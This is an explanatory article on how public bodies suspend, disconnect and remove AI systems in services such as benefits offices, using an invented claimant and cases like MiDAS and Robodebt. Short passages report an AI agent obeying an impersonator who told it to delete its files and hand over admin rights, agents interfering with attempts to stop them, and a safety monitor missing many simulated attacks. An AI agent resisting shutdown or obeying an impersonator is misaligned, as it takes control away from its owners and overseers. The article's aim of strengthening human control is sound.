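# Stopping and removing AI systems in public services: suspension, disconnection and supplier lock-in

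## What stopping and removing an AI system mean

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort claims, score people for risk, route cases to staff, draft decisions and run the data platforms that support this work. Stopping such a system means ending its influence on people's cases, temporarily or permanently, while the service continues. Switching off the software is often easier than keeping the service running without it. For example, a benefits office can turn a program off in minutes but then have no way to make that week's payments.

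In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional practice. Public debate tends to picture it as pressing a "kill switch", but Perez objects that a switch is only a device. Besides the technical means, stopping requires someone with the authority to use them, evidence that justifies using them, and a rule about whose knowledge counts. Even when all of these are in place, somebody still has to act. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, although a marked stop button was beside them and anyone was free to press it.

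### One claim and the systems it meets

In an invented example, Joan Pells, a school cook who has been unable to stand through a shift since her hip operation, applies for a disability benefit. Her claim passes through a decision chain, the sequence of human and automated steps that leads from a case to a decision and its effects.

| Step | What happens to Joan's claim | Where an AI system may act |
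|---|---|---|
| Intake | She uploads a form, payslips and a surgeon's letter | A language model reads the documents and fills in the data fields |
| Classification | The office files the claim under a type of benefit | A trained classifier picks the type |
| Risk score | The claim receives a number for the likelihood of error or fraud | A statistical model computes the number from past cases |
| Routing | The claim goes to quick payment or to a reviewer | A hand-written rule compares the score with a threshold |
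| Decision | A caseworker grants or refuses the benefit | A language model summarises the medical file and drafts the letter |
| Payment | Money reaches Joan's account each month | Coded rules calculate the amount |
| Appeal | Joan disputes the amount | A tool ranks appeals by urgency and assembles the file |

Very different machinery goes by the name of AI here. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort it into five kinds:

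- hand-coded systems, whose rules programmers write;
- glass-box systems, which learn their rules from data but leave them open to expert inspection;
- black-box systems, whose learned rules even experts cannot meaningfully inspect;
- general-purpose systems, such as large language models;
- agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on their surroundings.

The benefits eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California are hand-coded. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a tool that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is an interpretable model built on logistic regression.

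The kind of system affects who can stop it. A public body that holds the code of its routing rule can rewrite the rule. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an outside company usually trains a general-purpose model, and that the model often runs in a cloud the public body does not own. The public body then controls little more than its own connection to the model.

### Four interventions

Suppose the model gives Joan a high risk score because her address changed twice in a year. A reviewer sees that she moved in with her daughter after the operation, ignores the score and passes the claim on. This is an override. It affects only Joan's case, so the next claimant whose address changed twice in a year still gets the same high score.

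A suspension temporarily halts a system's use in every case but leaves its connections in place. For example, an office manager turns off scoring for all claims, but the model keeps its account and its feed of claims data, and one setting turns it back on. The EU AI Act treats overriding an output and halting the system as separate powers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system (the Act's category for sensitive uses) must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

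Disconnection goes further and cuts the system's links to data, accounts and later steps, so that it cannot receive cases or act on them. It works because a language model only produces text. The model drafts Joan's refusal letter, but an ordinary program with the password to the mail system sends it. Perez concludes that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program whatever the model produces.

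Removing an AI system means permanently withdrawing it from the decision chain and passing its work to people or to another system. Replacing last year's scoring model with this year's does not count. The Australian Government's *Decommission* guidance likewise applies decommissioning to the entire production system and treats retiring a model or a dataset as a different activity. The government's *Statement 40* requires agencies to first work out what else depends on the system and what alternatives the service needs in order to continue. *Statement 41* then requires them to disconnect or reconfigure the components that the system shared with others. For example, an agency that runs its classifier and its appeals tool on the same server cannot remove the classifier by wiping the server.

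Official documents use different terms for stopping an AI system. *Manage*, from the US standards institute NIST, refers to superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system, and uses "decommissioning" for both temporary and permanent withdrawal. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls for mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system. Repair may follow a suspension, but it is not a fifth way of stopping a system, because the repaired system returns to use. Whether it should return is often disputed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that some critics objected to a system's existence, an objection that improving its accuracy would not resolve.

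### Who might hold the power

The phrase "right to stop" has no settled legal meaning. It could refer to Joan's right to contest a decision, a caseworker's freedom to ignore a score, or a court's power to ban the system, and these have little in common. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

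Joan, the affected person, has the narrowest power. Data protection law gives people rights they can use against "specific instances of data processing" (*The Deployment of an AI System*, in the course text Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection). For justice and policing, the primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) calls for a right to human review of AI-informed decisions. These rights apply to individual cases. If Joan successfully objects to an automated decision, a person decides her claim afresh, but the model continues to score everyone else's. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* likewise lists the information people need to challenge an output and the means to decommission a system under separate headings.

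In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that people on Medicaid (US public health insurance for those on low incomes) received. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment, but state officials resisted. According to Johnson and colleagues, the state stopped using the algorithm three years later, after a state court had invalidated it.

Front-line officials see problems early. A caseworker who sees the same odd score on thirty files in one morning knows something her director does not, but she may only be able to override those thirty scores, not suspend the system. Other industries have dealt with this problem. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

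The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work (here the benefits office), can suspend the system and cut the links on its own side. Most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues examined ended because an organisation that had developed or used them chose to end them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk as the Act defines it (European Commission, *Article 26*). For systems on the Act's Annex III list, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

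The supplier is the company that provides the system, the model or the platform beneath it. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. A supplier that hosts the model can halt it without the deployer's consent, but may also lose income from a halt. Regulators and courts can order an unwilling deployer to stop using a system, though somebody with access to the system still has to carry out the order. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

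Perez describes the result as a mismatch in which the people with legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical capacity to do so, and the people best placed to notice the danger may have neither. The argument concerns agentic AI, where actions spread across many companies' tools, but an office that buys its risk score from a supplier already has part of the same problem.

### Where the claim waits

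The AI Act's "stop" button must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define this state. The idea is familiar from chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an explosion. Engineers therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order and commonly design it to move towards a safe state if it loses power.

By default, stopping the payment software in a benefits office also stops payments, which harms claimants whose rent is due. A safe state for a public service is a condition in which the service can wait after a stop without causing further harm, and somebody has to design it. For this office, it might mean that existing payments continue at the last confirmed amount, the office sends no refusals or demands for repayment, and new claimants receive an advance. The safe state differs from step to step. The office could do without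 a risk score for some weeks, but it could hardly do without the payment calculation past the next payday.

A safe state is only a temporary measure. A fallback keeps the service running while the system is off, for example by having staff read claims by hand or by using an older program or a simpler rule. NIST recommends that organisations regularly review their plans for such backups.

### Easy to suspend, hard to remove

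In a hypothetical example, Joan's office receives 1,000 claims a day. The score sends 800 to quick payment and 200 to reviewers, who can handle only 200 a day. On Monday at ten the manager suspends the score, which takes a minute. However, claims scored last week are still in the review queue because of their scores, and staff need until Thursday to sort them again. The time to stop, which runs from the order until the system no longer affects cases, is therefore three days.

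Meanwhile the routing rule needs a number that no longer arrives. If the office sends every new claim to the reviewers, 800 a day pile up. After ten working days 8,000 claims are waiting, or forty days' work for the whole review team even if nobody else applied. If the office sends everything to quick payment, Joan gets her money on time, and so does anyone who typed in a false income. It could also pick 200 claims a day at random for review, which keeps both queues moving but aims the checks less well. (How much less well depends on how good the score was, and doubt about that may be why the manager suspended it.)

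None of these is a replacement. The time to replace runs from the order until another arrangement does the system's full work. For this office, that means hiring and training reviewers or buying and testing another tool, which might take, say, nine months. An office that needs three days to stop its system and nine months to replace it can suspend the system at any time, but it cannot remove it soon without accepting a worse service until the replacement is ready.

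Lock-in and unavoidable integration can each keep an AI system in place. Lock-in is dependence on a supplier that makes leaving so expensive or slow that the customer stays against its preference. Unavoidable integration means that a deployer is legally free to remove a system but cannot keep the service running without it. The two often occur together, but an office that wrote its own scoring model has no supplier to leave and may still be unable to work without the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about far larger dangers, describes the second condition. It argues that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access and still find intervention harder and harder because it "lacks a workable alternative". The paper does not treat this outcome as inevitable, since tested fallbacks and retained human expertise make an interruption less disruptive.

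Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses two hypothetical hospitals to distinguish a lack of alternatives from a lack of authority. In one, a committee can order an AI system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it, so more legal power would do little to help. In the other, moving to a different system would be technically simple, but nobody has to consider a well-founded complaint, so a better backup would do little. Tran also treats a tested migration or a funded continuity plan as stronger evidence that an organisation can stop using a system than a termination clause in a contract.

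An AI system can become integrated in this way even if it makes no decisions. The model that summarises Joan's medical file, for example, formally only advises, and a caseworker signs every decision. In the first year, the caseworker reads the sixty-page file and then the summary. By the third year, the office has raised her daily target from nine files to twenty-five, because the summaries made that possible, and it no longer teaches new staff to read surgeons' letters. She still signs every decision, but the office can no longer make them on time without the model.

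Article 14 of the AI Act covers part of this problem. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Automation bias is a fault in one person's judgement, and training might correct it, but a caseworker with perfect judgement and twenty-five files a day would still need the summaries. The label "advisory" is therefore weak evidence that a service could do without a system.

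### The harm of running and the harm of stopping

A bad system left running does harm with every case it handles. In Arkansas, the cuts in home care hours fell on people with chronic disabilities who depended on that care, and no one in the state could explain the cuts to those who wrote in. Each month of delay added to the harm, and a later court victory could not restore the care they had missed.

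Stopping a useful system also hurts people, who may be just as poor or ill as those harmed by a faulty one. If the score in Joan's office was reasonably accurate, suspending it with no fallback but manual review would leave 800 people a day waiting for money that most of them are due. In Tran's first hospital, suspending the system would delay patients' treatment. Sometimes there is a risk of harm whether the system is stopped or kept running. The US National Eating Disorders Association had just dismissed its hotline staff when users reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. It withdrew the chatbot, but the staff had already left.

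The two harms also come to light at different speeds. Late payments bring phone calls within the week, but a skewed risk score can go unnoticed for years because Joan doesn't know that she has a score or what her neighbour's is. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. A manager who weighs only the complaints she has received will therefore lean towards leaving the system on.

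## How a system is switched off in a live service

To stop an AI system completely, an office also has to stop the work that the system has already passed on to other programs. When the manager of the office handling Joan's claim turns off the risk score on Monday morning, other programs have already acted on the score her claim received on Friday. One has put the claim in the review queue. Another has prepared a letter asking her to prove her address, and the letter is due to leave with the evening post at six. If she doesn't answer within fourteen days, a third program closes her claim. The letter can go out and the claim can be closed while the model is off.

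### From the order to the last letter

An order to stop a system has to name the system and come from someone entitled to give it, and the technician who carries it out needs a way to verify it. Perez recounts a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to. A technician who obeys any urgent email from "the director" is just as easy to fool. But an office that requires three signatures may not collect them in time to stop the day's letters from going out.

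The office then stops new cases from reaching the model. The usual mistake is to overlook one of the routes they take. Claims may come from the website, the telephone team's screen and the program that imports paper forms. Australia's employment department had a similar problem with a rule-based system (not AI) that penalised jobseekers. According to a release on Medianet (2025), the system unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments and then cancelled another 45 people's payments after a pause had begun. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* traces those 45 cases to section 42AM of the social security law, which the first pause apparently did not cover. Cancellations under that section paused only on 24 September 2024.

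The office can let claims already in progress run to the end, freeze them where they are, or send them back to the step before the score. Letting them run makes sense if the office is stopping the system because of its price and trusts its scores. If the scores are suspect, every claim that has one must go back. Freezing claims is risky because their deadlines keep running. If Joan's claim were frozen, her fourteen days would still run out, and the program that closes unanswered claims would close it.

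The scoring program also runs on a timetable. If a scheduled job rescores every open claim at two each morning, it will undo a stop that only changed the caseworkers' screens. For industrial machinery, guidance from the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen requires a machine's stop function to take priority over its start functions. An office has to create that priority itself by deleting the job and revoking the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the job uses.

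Revoking an AI agent's credentials can take several steps. In software from Okta, an identity-management company, an administrator must disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, which are temporary digital passes, but those it already holds keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

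Outputs that nobody has acted on yet are often the most urgent. A clerk can pull Joan's letter from the outgoing post until six, so the office should hold the letters before it looks for scheduled jobs that won't run until two in the morning. Perez proposes building in time to stop or undo an action, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted record recoverable. The proposal makes exceptions where delay is itself dangerous. Benefit payments would often need one, since a two-day hold on every payment could leave Joan unable to pay her rent.

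The people who run later steps also need to know that the system has been switched off. For example, a fraud team that receives a list of high-scoring claims every Friday could mistake an empty list for a week without fraud if no one has told them about the stop.

Finally, the office needs the system's logs, which record what it received and produced. Without them, the office can't tell which claimants had which score, or whom it owes a correction. It should copy the logs near the start of the sequence, because cutting the power can destroy or corrupt them, as Perez warns, and closing an account may lock the office out of the history stored there.

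### What happens to a claim when no answer comes

The routing rule keeps running after the scores stop, and its programmer may never have considered claims without scores. Suppose claims scoring above 70 go to review. The programmer could have written "if the score is above 70, review; otherwise pay", or "if the score is 70 or below, pay; otherwise review". The two rules treat every scored claim identically. But in many programming languages, neither comparison counts as true when the score is missing, so the rule applies its "otherwise" instruction. The first rule would then pay all 1,000 claims a day unchecked, while the second would send them all to reviewers who can handle only 200.

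Somebody should choose the default outcome for cases while the system is off. Approval suits payments that people already live on, because a claimant who misses a payment could lose her home, whereas a wrong approval costs the office some money.

Refusing by default is hard to defend, because a missing answer isn't evidence that a person doesn't qualify. Information Age reports that the Australian system similarly cancelled benefits as soon as an officer recorded a compliance failure, even though officers were supposed to weigh the person's circumstances first. A safer design would have held the case until an officer entered a decision.

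Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, a driver who ran over a warning charge on the rails had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. A benefits office can likewise hold new decisions by default, but Joan cannot wait indefinitely. The office has to pause her fourteen-day deadline during the hold, somebody has to work through the queue, and the advance for new claimants should cover her in the meantime.

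For her claim, the default differs at almost every step. If the model that reads her documents is off, a clerk fills in the fields by hand. Without a medical summary, the claim waits for a caseworker to read the file. Staff take appeals in order of arrival, but someone still has to look through them for people facing eviction.

### When an instant cut is the wrong stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, modelled on the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI. The escalator is the simplest, because anyone can see the danger and stopping is usually safe. Even so, Washington's Metro escalators had both a gentle stop for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, and an emergency button, which stopped them at once and could injure riders. Turning off the model that drafts Joan's letters is this simple kind of stop, because a caseworker can write them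 instead.

A payment program should finish its run before it loses its access. Suppose it has sent 600 of the day's 1,000 payments to the bank but records them only at the end of the run. If a technician cuts its access at that moment, 600 people have their money and the office has no record of who they are. Running the file again would pay those 600 people twice, but the other 400 would get nothing if the office left the run unfinished.

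On a railway, a stopped train endangers the one behind it. The 1898 rules sent the guard of a stalled train at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line to lay warning charges. On modern trains, a passenger can raise the alarm between stations without stopping the train, and the driver can carry on to a platform where people can get out. This only works if passengers know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A caseworker who reports thirty strange scores and gets no reply may likewise start ignoring the score without telling anyone.

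Machine-safety standards turn the manner of stopping into a formal choice. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the three categories of the international standard IEC 60204-1:

- category 0 removes the power immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power;
- category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Kollmorgen adds that a risk evaluation of the machine must determine the category. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), likewise lists normal, operational and emergency stops separately.

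By analogy, revoking every credential at once is a category 0 stop, the right one for a program that is sending out hundreds of false fraud accusations. Blocking new claims, finishing the payment run and then revoking access is category 1. A suspension resembles category 2 because the connections stay in place. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page rules out category 2 in case of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Robots and benefit claims are only loosely comparable, but the analogy suggests that an office facing active harm should follow a suspension quickly with disconnection.

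### Where to put the switch

The AI Act's "stop" button could sit in several places. For the risk score in Joan's office, six of them compare roughly as follows.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Minutes | Hides the score from staff, but the routing rule still uses it | Almost none |
| Feature setting | Minutes, if the setting exists | Turns off scoring for everyone, though scheduled jobs may bypass it | Little |
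| Workflow gate | Immediate for claims that reach it | Holds every claim at that point, including those already scored | A growing queue |
| Model connection | Immediate for new requests | Stops new scores and leaves old ones in use | Other tools on the same connection |
| Account permissions | Minutes, or longer if old tokens stay valid | Stops everything the account does | Other jobs that use the account |
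| Cloud host | Slow to arrange, then abrupt | Stops everything on the server unless a copy starts elsewhere | Unrelated services, and possibly the logs |

If the scores are suspect, the workflow gate is usually the best place to start. A gate is a rule between two steps that lets a claim through or holds it. Because it acts on the claim rather than the model, it can also hold claims the model has already scored. The office can cut the account's permissions afterwards.

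Shutting down a system at the cloud host is often less decisive than it appears. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written about a proposal by UK MPs for powers to shut down data centres, points out that resilient services are built to survive the loss of one. Traffic may move to another region, backups may start and queued tasks may continue. The shutdown can also interrupt other customers in the same building. Stopping only the intended system does less damage, but it requires an up-to-date record of what runs where.

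Designers can also build the switch in from the start. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets users or operators turn the AI component on and off while the rest of the system runs. A built-in guard allows the component to work only under conditions set in advance, such as a particular type of claim. A person can approve or override a decision before it takes effect, and a fallback mechanism can return the system to its state before the decision.

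That last feature would let a database change Joan's claim from "refused" back to "pending", but it can't recall a letter that has been sent. CSIRO also acknowledges that performance after the switch depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts. Its examples are vehicles, including a driverless minibus that a staff member on board can switch to manual by braking. Joan's office may not have someone ready to take over in the same way.

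### Features without a switch of their own

Some AI comes inside office or case-management software and has no separate off switch. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed public information on 30 widely used AI agents. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them and none for four others that run autonomously. On business platforms, the only choice was sometimes to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. (The index relies mainly on public documents, so some products may have switches that their makers never described.)

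Suppose the medical summaries in Joan's office come from a feature of this kind. An administrator could remove its access to medical files, but if it works through the caseworker's account, the caseworker loses access too. The administrator could hide the summaries, but the software may still produce them and use them in its search results. She could tell staff not to read them, but that is hard to enforce when a caseworker has twenty-five files to finish. The next update might turn the feature back on. If none of this is enough, the office must either keep the feature or shut down the software that holds every claim.

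### Agents spread over several services

An agent's work can continue after the office cuts off its model, in places that the office doesn't control. Suppose an agent collects missing documents for Joan's claim. It emails the school where she worked, books an assessment at a clinic, updates the claims database and sets a reminder for Thursday. If the office cuts off the model on Tuesday, the school still replies, the clinic still expects Joan, and the reminder starts the agent's program again on Thursday.

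Perez lists six points at which someone could halt such a system: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them, and stopping one does not stop activity elsewhere. If the office cuts off access to one tool, the program may retry or use another. Halting the system at any of these points does not reverse what the agent has already done.

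Some products offer a choice of how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. But Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents they reviewed gave users no easy way to intervene before the task ended.

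Some AI agents have interfered with attempts to stop them, so the off switch should be somewhere the agent can't change it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the switch as a separate layer of control outside the model's reasoning. A person should also be ready to use it, because automatic detection misses a lot. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

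To stop its agent, Joan's office needs a list of every account, scheduled job and outside service the agent can use. Staff can then revoke the accounts, freeze the queue of waiting tasks and review each completed action. They may decide to keep the clinic appointment, since Joan needs the assessment anyway.

### Turning it back on

A system that has been switched off also has to stay off. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by air brakes that depended on a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down. The brakes lost air pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. As Perez recounts, regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains, including removing a control from the cab so that nobody could drive off. The office can similarly lock the scoring setting and limit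 who may change it.

Aviation has a more developed practice for the return to service. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a return date. They lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez emphasises that the fleet's return depended on proof that the risk was gone. With a deadline such as "off for two weeks", Joan's score would come back whether or not anyone had found the fault.

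The office can gather some of that proof while the system is suspended. Staff have been deciding claims by hand, so a technician can run the repaired model on the same claims, without affecting live decisions, and compare its results with the staff's decisions. A manager who did not carry out the repair should then decide whether they match closely enough.

Restarting the system can also be dangerous, and Kollmorgen requires that resetting a machine's stop function not create a hazard. If the office reconnects the model with ten days of claims waiting, it could score 10,000 claims within the hour and send 2,000 of them to reviewers, which is ten days' work for the whole team. The program might also overwrite decisions staff made during the stop. To reduce these risks, the office could lock those decisions, start with fifty new claims a day and raise the number as long as reviewers keep agreeing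 with the scores. A caseworker has already decided Joan's claim by then, so it does not go back to the model.

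## Who stops failing public systems, and how long it takes

An office with a well-placed switch can still leave a failing system on for years. Perez breaks the decision to stop a system into four questions:

- What can people interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify the interruption?
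- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing it?

Joan's office can answer the first two questions well, because it can hold claims at the workflow gate and the manager has the authority to order the hold. It can't answer the third, because nobody has decided how many odd scores justify a suspension. The fourth may be the hardest. A caseworker noticed thirty strange scores herself, but the manager may treat her report as an anecdote until the supplier's engineer confirms it, and the supplier could lose income if the score is switched off.

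### What the incident record shows

Perez applied these questions to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Where the models disagreed, Perez applied rules registered in advance or decided the case personally. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

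In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, and neither did a withdrawal after the harm was complete. The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer's withdrawal of its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
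| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

The built-in cut-off, the nearest thing to the "kill switch" of public debate, was the rarest of the five.

The models also classified each incident by whether somebody could have stopped the system, and they rated a stop as possible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else stopped it.

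The pattern reverses for physical harm and agentic systems. Authority was missing in 92% of economic harm cases but only 20% of physical harm cases. It was missing in 87% of cases involving non-agentic systems but only 14% of those involving agentic ones, where people mostly lacked the technical means. On this evidence, an office using a risk score should first check who can order a stop, while an office using an agent should first check whether the order would work. Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic ones.

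These figures cover only reported incidents. If Joan's manager suspended the score on Monday and nobody wrote about it, the suspension would not enter the database, so the 80% is not a failure rate for AI in general. The coding is also uncertain. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five.

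The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps. Counting those 249 as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%. But deepfakes have little bearing on a benefits office, so it may be fairer to leave these cases out. Authority is then the main thing missing in 257 of the remaining 383 cases, or 67%.

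Public bodies that run their own systems are hard to classify because an agency may be able to turn off its program without any law requiring it to. One coder could record that a stop was available but unused, and another that nobody had the authority to require one. The models' classifications differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents.

Counting how many systems were stopped also leaves out how long it took to stop them. Perez's study records Australia's Robodebt scheme as stopped by a court, but the court stopped only one debt, and by then the scheme had been running for years.

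### Three systems and their dates

| | MiDAS (Michigan) | Robodebt (Australia) | SyRI (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2013 | Pilots in 2015, full online launch in September 2016 | Devised in 2014 |
| Early warning or challenge | Television reports from about spring 2015 | Government lawyers' advice, November 2014 | Lawsuit, 2018 |
| Stop | August 2015 | November 2019 | February 2020 |
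| Who stopped it | The agency that ran it | The minister, with a court case pending | A court |
| From that warning to the stop | Months | Five years | About two years |

Robodebt and MiDAS were simple automation. Robodebt divided a person's income by a number of fortnights, and MiDAS compared records to find discrepancies. SyRI produced lists of people to investigate, a task that either hand-written rules or a trained model could do.

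### Michigan: the agency stops itself

Before Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), its unemployment office was under pressure for catching too little fraud. State auditors estimated that the office's mistakes, including overpayments it never recovered, cost $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011). MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013 (Open Minds, *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System*, 2017). A state document described the $47 million system as designed to work without human intervention (FOX 17, *State audit shows UIA computer failures*, 2016).

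Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided fraud cases with no human backup for just over 22 months, from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and that some of the cases dated from 2007. The people it accused were the first to know it was failing. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), and by April 2016 the station had been reporting on such cases for about a year. The agency probably had a warning in its own files too, since state auditors later found that only 8% of appeals against computer-made fraud findings upheld the finding (Associated Press, 2017).

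The agency had the power to act throughout, and in August 2015 it handed fraud decisions back to trained staff. Its reasons for acting then are less clear, because the critical audits, the legislative hearings and a bill against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by computer all came afterwards.

Michigan's MiDAS system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. US Representative Sander Levin then called for a review of the rest, arguing that fully automated fraud findings had violated federal law (Michigan Public, 2016).

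The agency went on to review about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was lower than for accusations made without staff involvement, but still high. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information.

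In August 2015 the agency stopped using MiDAS to make findings of fraud but kept it for other steps in the decision chain. A later state audit found that the agency still relied on it extensively to detect fraud and planned to replace it the following year, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported.

### Australia: five years from advice to stop

Robodebt also relied on averaging. Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the thirteen fortnights she then spends on benefits. If her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, the system spreads it over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. She appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she owes a debt unless she can prove otherwise.

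The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. A former director at the department later called the advice "black and white", SBS reported. But a different department, Human Services, was designing the scheme and would run it.

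A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later examined what followed. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), two ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next month said no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

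Some staff also saw the problems. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and other staff who told the inquiry they had felt silenced. The 2015 pilots gave another warning. Only about 40% of the people contacted got in touch, so most people would receive a debt based on averaging simply because they had not answered.

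In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them.

The department did pause the online system in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and left out the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had changed since. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. (It made both of its findings on the balance of probabilities and referred neither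 official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.)

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The pause had strengthened the scheme, because ministers could now cite the Ombudsman's report against critics. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended putting Robodebt on hold, according to Victoria Legal Aid's timeline. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews of people's income before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five reviews came after the scheme's faults were public.

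People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a successful appeal did little to help other people. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it.

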